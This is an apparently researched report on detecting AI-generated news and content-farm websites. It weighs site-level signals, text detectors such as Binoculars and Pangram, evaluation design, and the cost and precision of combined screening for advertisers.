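AI-generated pictures are also very cheap. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, analysed the exposed code of AutoBait, the network of more than 200 advertising sites described earlier. Each slide cost about 4 cents to illustrate, so pictures for the longest articles, which had 56 slides, cost about $2.24. That is almost all of the reported cost of under $2.25 a page. The operators told the model to make the images look like ordinary phone photos and not AI-generated, so they probably expected readers or software to look for signs of AI.

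Comparing images can still work within a group of suspect sites if the group includes at least two from the same network. The AutoBait sites looked like independent lifestyle blogs, but Nagornov and colleagues found the same articles and images on all of them. Comparing the 200 sites with one another would quickly find the copies, whereas searching the wider web for an earlier original would fail because none exists.

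Stolen portraits cause a different error. The Tidings showed a real journalist's picture beside that journalist's real name. Searching for the same face under two names, which exposed Jimmy Rustling, would miss this because both copies of the picture carry the same name. A program might even count the match as evidence that the author was real.

### Contact details and owners

The Tidings had a contact form and an email address for its news desk. Haas wrote to both and got no answer. The Washington Independent, a generated site at the former web address of a defunct news site, answered WORLD's enquiry only with a standard message listing its advertising and promotional services. The South Florida Standard's administrators replied to the Florida Trib by email but refused to identify themselves. A check that looked only for contact details would have passed all three sites.

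McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told WORLD that operators often give invalid email addresses or don't respond. An automatic check would catch some invalid addresses but would miss a mailbox that nobody reads. An unanswered message is weak evidence because busy, honest newsrooms ignore mail too. To interpret silence, a researcher would have to send the same enquiry to small honest outlets and compare the reply rates.

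Operators who earn money from other businesses, for example by selling promotion, have a reason to publish a working address because buyers need to reach them. He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical machine-written sites that carried no advertisements but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian service through which websites pay for links that raise their search rankings. Whether a generated site has working contact details may therefore depend more on how its operator earns money than on whether it has a newsroom.

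Information about owners seems more useful than email addresses. Sadeghi said that most of these sites have anonymous registrations, and WORLD adds that they hide information about their funding and oversight. The Tidings did name an owner, Difference Media, and said the company had bought the paper in 2021, which would have looked plausible to a reader who checked only the site. Difference Media is a Texas company founded to promote Christian music, and an official there told Haas that it owned no newspapers. The 2021 date was also impossible, because another company owned the Tidings until the paper closed in 2023.

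### Domain age and advertising

The AI-written sites that He and Govindan studied mostly belong to businesses, such as plumbers, clinics and software companies, so the results only suggest what might hold for news sites. The results are still useful because He and Govindan compared thousands of AI-written sites with thousands of others.

A recent domain is a traditional warning sign because fake sites tend to be short-lived. Of the 2,470 machine-written sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results for how-to questions, 67.6% had an archived page from before 2023, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to fill a site with articles. A rule that flagged only sites without such a page would miss about two-thirds of these machine-written sites.

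That percentage is probably too high for generated news sites as a whole. Older sites may appear in search results more easily, while Storm-1516 registers hundreds of new domains. But old domains are common among the news cases too. Kate Knibbs, a reporter for Wired, found AI-generated articles on the former address of The Hairpin, a defunct independent blog. *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, from the Online Journalism Awards, also describes a Serbian entrepreneur with more than 2,000 such sites, including the former addresses of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website.

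A gap in a site's history is a better clue than its age. Among the machine-written sites with archived pages from before 2023, 13.7% had an earlier history but no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with 4.2% of other sites. Another 19.5% had looked almost unused before ChatGPT, compared with 1.6%. The remaining two-thirds had neither kind of gap, and many of them seem to have switched to AI while in use. Among sites with enough archived pages to compare, the typical machine-written site gained new pages 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's launch as before, while other sites slowed to 0.7 times their earlier rate. A rise in this rate could therefore help to find an established news site that a new owner has filled with generated articles, though it would also flag an honest outlet that had just hired more reporters.

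For advertising, He and Govindan looked at up to three pages on each of 10,070 machine-written sites and 13,851 others.

| Feature | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| AdSense, Google's basic advertising service | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic, another service open to small sites | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Raptive, PubMatic, Sovrn or Mediavine, which are choosier or aim for higher revenue | 3.7% | 6.3% |
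| Links for subscriptions or donations | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Tools for building an audience, such as newsletter software | 2.3% | 7.1% |

The machine-written sites seem to earn money from single visits, while other sites more often try to bring readers back. The lack of a subscription or donation link is weak evidence about an individual site, because 91.4% of other sites also lack one, compared with 96.9% of machine-written sites. Having a link is better evidence that a site is not machine-written, since other sites are nearly three times as likely to have one. News sites may also differ from plumbers' sites on this signal, because many honest papers depend on subscriptions.

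Advertisements from large companies do not show that a site is genuine. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube beside the false Coca-Cola story. The Tidings carried banner and video advertisements from several major services, and Google removed its advertisements from particular pages only after Haas asked about the site.

Advertisers can also check a site's ads.txt file, which lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. DoubleVerify found nearly identical copies of this file across the Synthetic Echo sites. The file helps advertisers check whether a seller has permission, but any site can publish one, so its presence doesn't show that the site is honest.

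### The cost of faking each signal

Hounsel and colleagues argued that operators would struggle to evade their detector because many of its important features were hard to change. An operator can easily switch a WordPress theme or renew an expired certificate. But moving to a better hosting company or registering a domain for longer costs money, and taking words like "news" out of the address may make readers trust the site less. Their main example was a domain's lifespan, which an operator can change only by planning far ahead or buying an established domain.

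Buying an old domain isn't much of an obstacle for operators of generated sites. Axios reports that many of the AutoBait domains held legitimate content until their owners let the registration lapse. One had belonged to a financial blogger who had died. Minihane lost a personal website the same way, and someone filled it with text that linked to an essay-writing service. An operator with more than 2,000 sites is unlikely to pay much for each address, although a well-known name could cost much more than an obscure one.

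An old domain also brings visitors and an established history with search engines. Hounsel and colleagues treated buying one as a cost of avoiding detection, but an operator who relies on advertising may want one anyway and avoid the detector by accident. Brown Brothers Media bought whole publications. The company said in 2025 that its sites had more than 50 million page views a month, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian, so even an expensive purchase might pay for itself. Losing domain age as a signal may not have hurt the 2020 detector badly, since it ranked low among the detector's features.

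The argument about news words is stronger. Operators who pose as newspapers still choose names like the Charleston Sentinel, one of the sites linked to the South Florida Standard. But honest newspapers choose such names too, which limits the feature's value as a sign of a fake site.

Staff pages, author names and email addresses now take little time or money to produce. Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant could create a local news site with a mission statement, a masthead, biographies, email addresses and articles in 15 minutes, using a $10 domain name. Chapin said the experiment's 17 sites attracted about 44,000 visitors in total. It hadn't worked very well, Chapin said, because search engines could tell the sites from established newspapers. Search engines presumably use evidence from outside the site, such as which other websites link to it.

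Checking information about a site's writers takes far longer than inventing it. To trace the eight writers at the Tidings, Haas searched social media and contacted former employers. Few researchers could do that for thousands of sites, which is a good reason to prefer signals that are hard to produce.

Signals are harder to fake when they require time or a traceable identity. A reporter's career leaves articles at different outlets over several years, which an operator can't create in 15 minutes but can steal, as happened at the Tidings. Registering a company leaves a record that others can check. An advertising company has some information about whoever it pays, even if the public doesn't. Honest publishers may lack these signals too. A volunteer who runs a town website may never have registered a company, and a reporter who covers dangerous people may have good reasons to publish without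 a name.

Operators can also change a site once they know someone is examining it. More than half of the Tidings' writers disappeared from its staff page after Haas began contacting them, and other names replaced theirs on existing articles. The South Florida Standard's administrators removed staff biographies and then took the whole site offline. Brown Brothers Media deleted large amounts of content when Futurism started asking questions. A researcher should save a full copy of a site before writing to anyone, because a site with a false masthead could have none a week later.

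In the table below, "cost to fake" means what an operator would have to spend to make the signal look as it does on an honest site.

| Signal | Human-run fake sites | Generated sites | Cost to fake | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor domain | Present in well-known cases such as abcnews.com.co | Present in Synthetic Echo, absent where names are generic or invented, and hidden where the site uses a real outlet's old address | Almost nothing, since any other name will do | Reports on large networks, but no share for generated sites overall |
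| Missing masthead | Present at the Boston Tribune | Often reversed, with invented or stolen staff | Minutes | Several detailed cases, no count |
| Absent byline | Present on the story about the Pope | Often reversed, with about eight author profiles per site in one network | Minutes | One count from 2024 and many cases |
| Recycled images | Present in the Rustling portrait | Often absent, because AI-generated pictures have no earlier copy, but a network may reuse its own | About 4 cents a picture | A few cases, including one network of lifestyle sites |
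| Missing contact details | Partly present at the Boston Tribune, which gave only a Gmail address | Often absent, though the address may be invalid or nobody may answer | Almost nothing for email, more for a real office and telephone | A few cases and one analyst's general description |
| Hidden or false owner | Private registration was a moderately useful feature in 2020 | Present in several cases | Nothing to type a name, but a matching company record can expose the operator | A few cases and one analyst's general description |
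| Recent domain | Common, though failed lookups distort some of the data | Mixed, since 67.6% of machine-written sites in Bing's results had pages from before 2023 | Often low for a lapsed domain, high for a working publication | Large sample, but mostly not news |
| Low-end advertising | Mixed results | Slightly more common on machine-written sites | Lost revenue, or the effort of getting into a better service | Large sample, but mostly not news |

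## Testing whether a detector carries over to generated sites

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a detector trained on human-run fake sites and then run on generated ones. Hounsel and colleagues ran their live trial before ChatGPT existed, and Papadopoulos and Markatos tried their detector on newly rated sites from the month ChatGPT came out. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who trained detectors on article text and then tested them on articles that a language model had written or reworded. Some of these detectors performed well and others failed almost completely, and the choice of training articles explains much of the difference.

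### Articles that a model reworded

Journalists use the name "pink slime" for cheap, mass-produced articles on sites that pose as local newspapers and hide who funds them. For *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025), Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues sampled 40,000 articles from a collection covering 1,093 such outlets. About three-quarters were near-copies of one another, such as the same report on gas prices with different place names. The researchers kept 9,473, added 10,000 articles from legitimate local news, and trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to tell the two kinds apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 89%.

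Next they had several language models reword the pink slime articles and ran the same detector on them. The F1 score fell to 69% for articles reworded by Gemma 2B, a small open model, to 50% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 48% for GPT-4o mini. The legitimate articles were unchanged, so the score fell only because the detector missed more pink slime. If the score refers to the pink slime class, recall dropped from about 87% to about 35%.

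Further training on reworded articles raised the F1 score on such articles to 74% or 75%, while the score on the original articles fell by only one to three percentage points. Retraining recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss caused by rewording. It might recover less in practice if the articles were reworded by a model the detector had not seen in training, a case Shahriar and colleagues don't describe testing.

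In other ways the experiment was harder on detectors than real life. The researchers told the models to remove the traits that identified pink slime by writing longer articles with more complex sentences, fewer adjectives and a neutral tone. An operator who only wants cheap articles might not give those instructions. Much of the original pink slime also came from software that filled in templates, so the experiment compares an old kind of automation with a new one, rather than human writing with model writing.

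Shahriar and colleagues also ran three fake news detectors on the original pink slime. Sixty percent of the articles were flagged by none of the detectors, and only 7% by all three. The detectors correctly separated pink slime from legitimate local news 51% to 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. Many pink slime articles are real news from agencies or automated reports from genuine data, so they contain little that a detector trained on false stories would flag. Such a detector would have the same trouble with generated sites that paraphrase accurate journalism.

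### Fake stories that a model wrote

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) got a much better result in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. They started with real and fake stories about celebrities. ChatGPT wrote a new fake article from the title and description of each original fake, and it paraphrased real articles to produce true stories in its own wording. The researchers then trained detectors on different mixtures of these articles and measured each detector's accuracy on each kind. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT.

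| Training articles | Real, by people | Real, reworded by a model | Fake, by people | Fake, by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake, all by people | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| Real by people, fake by a model | 98% | 20% | 12% | 100% |
| Real half by people and half by a model, fake by people | 76% | 97% | 80% | 20% |

A detector trained only on human writing caught 85% of the machine-written fakes, a higher share than it caught of the human-written ones. In the other two rows, the detector seems to have learned to identify who wrote an article instead of whether it was true. When every fake in training came from a model, it treated machine writing as a sign of falsehood and missed 88% of the human-written fakes. When half the real articles in training came from a model and none of the fakes did, it treated machine writing as a sign of truth and missed 80% of the machine-written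 fakes.

The 85% is probably too optimistic for real use, because each machine-written fake kept the subject and false claim of a human-written one and so resembled material the detector had already seen. On a small collection of political stories, the detector still caught 78% of the machine-written fakes, but it also labeled 69% of the real human-written articles as fake.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found a way to reduce a detector's reliance on the shortcut. They first trained a RoBERTa detector on fake news written by people and by language models, but only on real news written by people. It correctly classified 24% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. After they added paraphrased true articles to the training data, that figure rose to 91%, and the share of human-written fakes it caught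 rose from 78% to 84%.

Another approach is to test separately for machine authorship and falsehood. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, trained one detector to judge whether GPT-4o had written a text and another to judge whether the text was false. On all four of their collections, the pair was more accurate than a single detector that sorted texts into four classes. The gain ranged from 2 percentage points on the largest collection to 13 on the smallest. Separate tests make sense for sites too, because many generated sites publish little that is false.

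### Why site results could differ

When a model rewords an article, it changes the words that a text detector examines but not the site's address. The staff page changes only if the operator asks for a new one. A detector that relies on site signals might therefore hold up better than the pink slime detector did.

A detector that uses the checklist could do worse on generated sites than on human-made ones, because invented staff and authors make a generated site look more honest. By contrast, the text detector that Su, Cardie and Nakov trained on human writing was slightly more likely to flag a fake if a model had written it. A text detector also draws on many small cues in the wording, while the checklist has only five signs, so losing two or three would leave little to detect.

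He and Govindan come closest to testing whole sites, though their detector reads text too. It scores 15 pages from a site with Binoculars, a free text detector, and classifies the site from the spread of the scores. It was trained on the 2014 sites and the copies with machine-written text. The detector missed only about 2% of the Wix sites from April 2025, but all of those from after Wix's overhaul. It also missed all seven test sites written by each of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but caught most of the seven by DeepSeek V3.2. Replacing Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector made it possible to identify all the Wix sites from after the overhaul.

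A text detector can fail on generated sites just because a newer model wrote the text. A new model's wording wouldn't affect a detector that checks contact details, but a new website builder that fills in the contact page and invents an editor would.

### Three tests and what each would show

A direct test needs human-run fake sites from two periods as well as AI-generated ones. The older sites could come from PolitiFact's list, which ends in November 2017. The later ones could come from sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low for failed fact checks between 2018 and ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

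| Test | Train on | Test on | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Human-run fake sites up to 2017 | Human-run fake sites from 2018 to November 2022 | Fake sites changed even while people ran them |
| Transfer | Human-run fake sites up to 2017 | Generated sites | The detector doesn't carry over, because of age, machine writing or both |
| Retraining | Generated sites | Generated sites of other operators | The signals can't identify generated sites |

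Generated sites are also newer sites, so the ageing test helps separate the effect of age from the effect of generated text. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 on sites from the training period, 0.93 in the ageing test and 0.70 in the transfer test. Age then explains little of the fall. If the ageing test had given 0.72, the switch to generated sites would have added almost nothing to the fall. The test can't separate the two effects completely, because the web kept changing after 2022. A researcher could add human-run fake sites from 2023 onwards, but would need good evidence that people wrote the articles.

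Retraining the detector on generated sites shows whether a poor transfer result can be fixed with the same signals. If the AUC on generated sites is 0.70 after training on human-run sites and 0.90 after training on generated ones, the signals work and only their weights were wrong. If both AUCs are near 0.70, the researcher needs different signals.

The sites in the retraining test should also have launched later than those in the training data, because operators' habits change quickly. When NewsGuard had found only 125 generated sites, it reported that such sites generally published articles without bylines. Many later sites credit invented authors. A detector trained on the early sites could learn to rely on missing bylines, which have since become a much less useful sign.

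In all three tests, the researcher should measure every site from an archived copy, even if the site is still online. Mixing archived and live sites may have misled Hounsel and colleagues' detector.

The honest outlets matched to each group of fake sites should include start-ups from the same years, because a detector trained only on established newspapers could easily flag a new outlet with two staff as fake.

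Some of the honest outlets in the dataset should use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classified about 9% of newly published newspaper articles as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller local outlets. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI. Leaving such newspapers out would make a text detector look better than it is. They must also appear in both the training and test sets. If they appear only in the training set, where the fake sites are run by humans, the detector could learn to treat features common on AI-assisted sites as signs of honesty, as the RoBERTa detector did with machine-written text.

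### Two simpler detectors for comparison

An AUC of 0.85 for the checklist would be unimpressive if a single simple measurement did as well. Domain age is the obvious one to test, since human-run fake sites tend to be short-lived. But age can't help much in a sample where the researcher has matched fake and honest sites by launch date, so this comparison needs a second, unmatched sample that reflects what a search engine or advertiser would see. Age could even mislead in the matched sample. A generated site launched on a lapsed domain may have an older address than an honest start-up from the same month, so a rule that flags young domains would flag the start-up.

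The other method to compare against is a text detector. He and Govindan estimate that Pangram would cost a little over a dollar per site at 15 pages each, so a test on 1,000 sites is affordable even though a survey of the whole web isn't. Some of the labels would have to come from outside NewsGuard's list to avoid circularity.

A text detector's verdict on a single article can't reliably show whether the whole site is AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), by Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos, describes a test on 105 articles from seven domains that journalists and other experts had documented as AI-generated. The detector, Pangram, flagged 58 of the articles (55%). It may have missed the other 47, or some of them may have been written by people and copied by the sites.

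The researcher should set each detector to flag the same share of honest outlets, say 1%, and compare how many generated sites each one catches. Comparing a strict text detector with a lenient checklist would only show that lenient detectors catch more.

### Keeping operators apart

All of an operator's sites should go in either the training set or the test set. Shahriar and colleagues did the same with each cluster of similar articles, because many articles still followed common templates after the near-copies were removed. The difficulty with sites is finding out who runs them.

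Advertising accounts provide the clearest links between sites. He and Govindan looked at 2,093 sites with an AdSense account number or an affiliate tag, a code that credits a site for sales. Of these, 256 shared their number or tag with at least one other site. Sharing was about twice as common among machine-written sites, at 17.3% compared with 8.8%. Identical software is weaker evidence, because unrelated sites may buy the same package.

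The timing of coverage can also reveal links between sites. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* recorded when each of about 4,000 news sites covered the same stories, and used an algorithm to infer which sites tended to copy from which. This exposed a network of right-leaning sites posing as local news, all run by the company Metric Media.

The researcher can then join linked sites into groups. If one site shares an advertising account with a second, and the second shares stories with a third, all three go on the same side of the split. It is better to join too many sites than too few, because wrongly joining two operators wastes a little data, while missing a link can inflate the result. The groups should also include an operator's sites that are not mostly machine-written. He and Govindan found such sites in 24 of the roughly 85 groups they linked through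 accounts and tags.

### Why 358 sites can count as one

If the people behind Storm-1516 made the same choices about staff pages and contact details on all 358 of the network's sites on NewsGuard's list, examining the second site adds almost nothing to what the first one showed. Statisticians have a standard formula for this:

effective number of sites = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sites in the group and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than sites run by different operators) to 1 (identical). With n = 358, an r of 0.9 gives 1.1 effective sites, an r of 0.5 gives 2.0, and even an r of 0.1 gives only 9.8. The value of r differs between signals. For example, Storm-1516 uses both impostor domains and invented newspaper names, so its sites' addresses may be less alike than their staff pages.

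Ignoring who operates each site can badly distort the measured recall. Suppose a detector catches all 358 of these sites because they share one flaw, but only 30 of 100 other sites, each run by a different operator. Counting sites gives a recall of 388 out of 458, or 85%. Counting each operator once gives 31 out of 101, or 31%, which is a much better estimate of recall on a new operator's site.

The number of operators therefore limits the test more than the number of sites does. With 100 operators in the test data and a recall near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Training can need far fewer examples if the detector has few adjustable parameters. The detector from He and Govindan has only ten, and in their main test it missed 1.9% of the generated sites after training on ten such sites and 1.5% after training on 400.

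### A worked example with invented figures

The figures below are invented and illustrate only how a detector can lose recall. They give the share of each kind of site that shows each sign.

| Sign | Human-run fake sites | Generated sites | Real outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor domain | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Missing masthead | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Absent byline | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Recycled images | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
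| Missing contact details | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Suppose the detector flags any site with two or more signs. Suppose also that the signs are independent, so that a site without a masthead is no more likely than any other site of its kind to lack contact details. For generated sites, the chance of no signs at all is the product of the chances that each one is missing:

P(none) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.3175

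To get the chance of exactly one sign, take each sign in turn and replace its chance of being missing with its chance of being present. For the impostor domain, that means multiplying by 0.2 / 0.8. Adding up the five cases gives:

P(one) = 0.3175 × (0.2/0.8 + 0.3/0.7 + 0.1/0.9 + 0.1/0.9 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.4221

P(two or more) = 1 − 0.3175 − 0.4221 = 0.2604

The same steps for the other two kinds of site give these results:

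| Kind of site | No signs | One sign | Two or more (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run fake sites | 1.7% | 11.4% | 87.0% |
| Generated sites | 31.8% | 42.2% | 26.0% |
| Real outlets | 66.2% | 28.9% | 4.9% |

The detector catches 87% of human-run fake sites but only 26% of generated ones, and it wrongly flags 4.9% of real outlets in both cases. Lowering the threshold to a single sign would raise recall on generated sites to 68%, but the detector would then flag 34% of real outlets. With the number of signs as the score, the AUC falls from 0.96 for human-run sites to 0.70 for generated ones, so changing the threshold can't recover most of the lost performance.

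Removing one sign at a time, while still requiring two of the remaining four, shows how much each contributes.

| Sign removed | Human-run fakes caught | Generated sites caught | Real outlets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 26.0% | 4.9% |
| Impostor domain | 82.4% | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Missing masthead | 69.6% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| Absent byline | 73.7% | 21.7% | 1.8% |
| Recycled images | 77.3% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
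| Missing contact details | 73.7% | 13.8% | 2.8% |

Removing the missing-byline signal lowers the detector's recall on human-run fake sites by 13 percentage points, so anyone who tested only on those would keep it. But removing it lowers recall on generated sites by only 4 points and cuts the share of real outlets flagged by more than half. In these figures, generated sites lack bylines less often than real outlets do, so a missing byline is weak evidence that a site is real. The impostor-domain signal adds only about 5 points of recall on human-run sites, but on generated sites it accounts for a third of the detector's recall and causes almost no false alarms.

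In practice, the signs are unlikely to be independent. A volunteer newspaper that never wrote a staff page may never have written a contact page either. If every real outlet without contact details also lacked a masthead, with each sign as common as before, the share of real outlets flagged would rise from 4.9% to 9.2%. If the two signs always appeared together on generated sites, recall there would rise from 26% to 33%. A researcher with real data can avoid assuming independence by counting how many sites of each kind show two or more signs.

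## Combining the checklist with other evidence and deciding when to act

With the hypothetical signal rates above, a rule that required two checklist signs caught only about a quarter of generated sites. The wording of the articles is useful extra evidence because listing a fake editor doesn't change it. But text detectors go out of date when new models appear, and the DeGenTWeb study shows how quickly that can happen.

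### How DeGenTWeb judges a whole site

Binoculars, the free detector behind DeGenTWeb, needs no retraining for each new model. It runs a passage through two versions of an older language model, Falcon-7B, which estimate how probable each word is given the words before it. It then divides the improbability of the passage's words by the improbability that one version assigns to the other's predictions. People choose unexpected words more often than models do, so human writing tends to score higher.

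A single page gives an unreliable score. With one cut-off for every page, Binoculars recognised only 87.0% of the pages on the machine-written test sites. Menus, product lists and very short texts also confuse it. DeGenTWeb therefore works in four steps:

1. It extracts each page's main text and leaves out menus and footers.
2. It discards pages that aren't English, have fewer than 200 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 150 words), consist largely of lists or repetition, or share more than half their text with other pages on the site.
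3. It scores 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars.
4. It calculates nine percentiles of those scores, from the 10th to the 90th, and passes them to a linear classifier, which multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

The percentiles show whether a site is consistent. If a person wrote most of the articles and a model wrote a few, only the lowest percentiles drop, whereas all nine drop if a model wrote everything.

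Most of the accuracy comes from choosing the right pages, as these error rates from He and Govindan show.

| Pages included | Human-written sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Without short pages | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also without lists, repetition and other non-prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also without pages that mostly repeat others on the site | 0.12% | 1.5% |

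The number of pages also affects accuracy. With one page per site, the classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written sites. The researchers ran each experiment 30 times with different random splits and reported the error rate that nine in ten runs did not exceed. On the sites they made in 2025, that rate was 2.2% for the Wix builder and 2.6% for the B12 builder.

DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged htmlbible.com because the Bible appears many times in language models' training data, which makes its words easy for them to predict. It also wrongly flagged one of HP's shopping sites because the text it checked mistakenly included disclaimers from the page footers.

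The 0.12% comes from sites archived in 2014, and results from an earlier version of the detector are a reason for caution. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) reported that it classified all 120 of their test sites correctly. But when they ran it on 1,315 sites archived entirely before ChatGPT's launch, it flagged 16 of them, or 1.22%. They blamed pages that had got past their filters, which they later tightened. Even so, the small test had not revealed a false positive rate above 1% on ordinary websites.

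DeGenTWeb also cannot classify many sites. The Bing searches led to 59,046 sites, but only 18,169 yielded the 15 usable pages it needs. It would not classify a village newsletter that posts ten notices a year, or a site in French.

### New models and the cost of keeping up

DeGenTWeb missed all 67 sites that He and Govindan made after Wix's overhaul because the text got Binoculars scores typical of human writing. The median page scored 0.97, up from 0.86 on the old Wix sites.

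The researchers couldn't see what Wix had changed, so they also tested seven sites from each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site by five of the nine, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did better on MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5. Seven sites is a small sample, so a detector that misses all seven could still catch up to about a third of such sites. Chance is a much less likely explanation for missing all 67 Wix sites. The best free alternative the researchers tried, a detector called L2D, missed 43% of the new Wix sites.

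When He and Govindan tested Pangram's commercial detector on 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 human-written pages from 2014, it classified all 1,320 correctly. A single cut-off on the Binoculars score could have classified at most 62.5% of them correctly. But the Pangram test cost about $100. At that rate, checking 15 pages on each of 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars on a rented processor.

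A paid detector needs frequent updates too. In May 2026 Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its software had recently been classifying some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released a new version to correct this. Epoch AI, a research group, then tested the updated detector on 495 passages that people had written before 2022 and 297 that 2026 models had written from simple prompts. It made no mistakes on either set, but it missed about a tenth of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. None of the passages were news. Even with no errors on the 495 human passages, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per passage, so the test can't show that it is as low as one in a thousand.

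Machine translation may also make detection less reliable. Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English newspaper articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the results. The scores for AI writing fell by 13% on average, and Pangram generally still classified articles by people as human. That protects honest outlets that publish translations, but it could also hide the French sites Manach describes that translate articles from Politico and Euronews.

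Open Pangram, a pair of free models that can run on a laptop, is a cheaper option for researchers. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used one of them on 490,000 web pages and ran 62,370 of those through the commercial version. Their results matched on 96% of the pages tested with both, with a kappa of 0.61. The free model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the commercial one flagged very few. Pangram bars commercial use of the free models, so an advertising company couldn't use them to block sites. It also says that nobody should use them to enforce rules about AI at work or in education.

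Site signals don't depend on a model's wording, and they take little extra work to collect because a program has to download the pages anyway. They are a reasonable way to choose which sites to spend a dollar on for paid text detection, provided this first filter lets most generated sites through, since the sites it rejects never reach the better detector.

### Following shared accounts

A site that shows Google AdSense advertisements has a publisher ID in its code that Google uses to pay the owner. Once an analyst has confirmed that a site is generated, a program can search a web archive for other pages with the same ID and add those sites to the list for checking. Codes that credit a site for sales can be used in the same way. Google's analytics codes are less useful than they used to be because they no longer show the account number that an owner's sites shared, but archived pages still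 contain the old codes.

The code-sharing rates that He and Govindan found, 17.3% for machine-written sites and 8.8% for others, are probably too low, because their sample would have left out many sister sites. The method also doesn't work on sites without an AdSense ID or a sales code, and only 2,093 of the roughly 24,000 sites they examined had either.

Shared accounts can connect sites that look unrelated. Eight Australian regional sites, including whitsundays.guide, used two combinations of software but sent their advertising income to one account. In the cluster of 18 sites with fictitious authors, 14 used six combinations between them. An operator can easily change a template, but splitting the income means opening more accounts with a company that checks who it pays.

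A site can be linked to a generated site without being generated itself. Of the 256 sites that shared an ID or code, 171 (two-thirds) were machine-written, compared with 42% of all sites in the collection. Some owners run both kinds of site, and a web agency might put several clients' advertising through its own account. A shared account is therefore a good reason to examine a site but not to block it.

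### Ten thousand sites, worked through

Suppose an advertising company has 10,000 news-like sites to check and 5% of them, or 500, are AI-generated. At the invented rates, the two-sign rule catches 130 of the 500 and wrongly flags 462 of the other 9,500. Its precision is 130 / 592, or 22%.

A text detector with 98% recall and a 0.12% false positive rate catches 490 of 500 AI-generated sites and wrongly flags 11 others, so about 98% of the sites it flags are AI-generated. These figures change as operators switch to models the detector can't recognise.

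| Generated sites that use such models | Caught | Honest outlets flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 11 | 98% | 98% |
| Half | 245 | 11 | 96% | 49% |
| Nine in ten | 49 | 11 | 82% | 10% |
| All | 0 | 11 | 0% | 0% |

Precision barely changes when a detector misses half of the generated sites, so a company that checks only flagged sites would think its detector was working well. The remedy is to do as He and Govindan did and make a few new sites whenever an important model or website builder comes out, to see whether the detector catches them.

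Combining the methods helps. The next table assumes that the free detector misses half of the generated sites. It also assumes that the paid detector catches 98% of generated sites of every kind, wrongly flags 0.12% of honest outlets, and costs $1.14 per site. The paid detector's rates are guesses, since nobody has published its error rates on whole news sites.

| Method | Sites sent to the paid detector | Generated sites caught | Honest outlets flagged | Precision | Cost of text detection |
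|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free detector on every site | 0 | 245 | 11 | 96% | $30 |
| Paid detector on sites with two or more signs | 592 | 127 | 1 | 99% | About $670 |
| Paid detector on sites with at least one sign | 3,553 | 334 | 4 | 99% | About $4,000 |
| Free detector on every site, then paid detector on unflagged sites with at least one sign | 3,382 | 416 | 15 | 97% | About $3,900 |
| Paid detector on every site | 10,000 | 490 | 11 | 98% | About $11,400 |

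The two-sign rule is a bad first filter because it discards three-quarters of the generated sites before anyone reads their text. The one-sign rule has very low precision as a verdict, but using it as a filter only wastes some money. Running the free detector first catches 82 more generated sites than the one-sign filter alone, for about the same cost. The free detector catches sites that older models wrote, including those with convincing staff pages, and the paid detector is used to look for the rest.

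This method still leaves 6,362 sites that nobody has examined closely, of which 81 are generated. The company wouldn't know that number, but it could estimate it by sending 500 of the 6,362 sites, chosen at random, to the paid detector for about $570. It would probably find about six generated sites, which would suggest 76 in the whole group. With so few finds, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 165.

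For an individual site, the company can combine evidence by multiplying odds:

odds after a result = odds before × (share of generated sites with that result / share of honest outlets with it)

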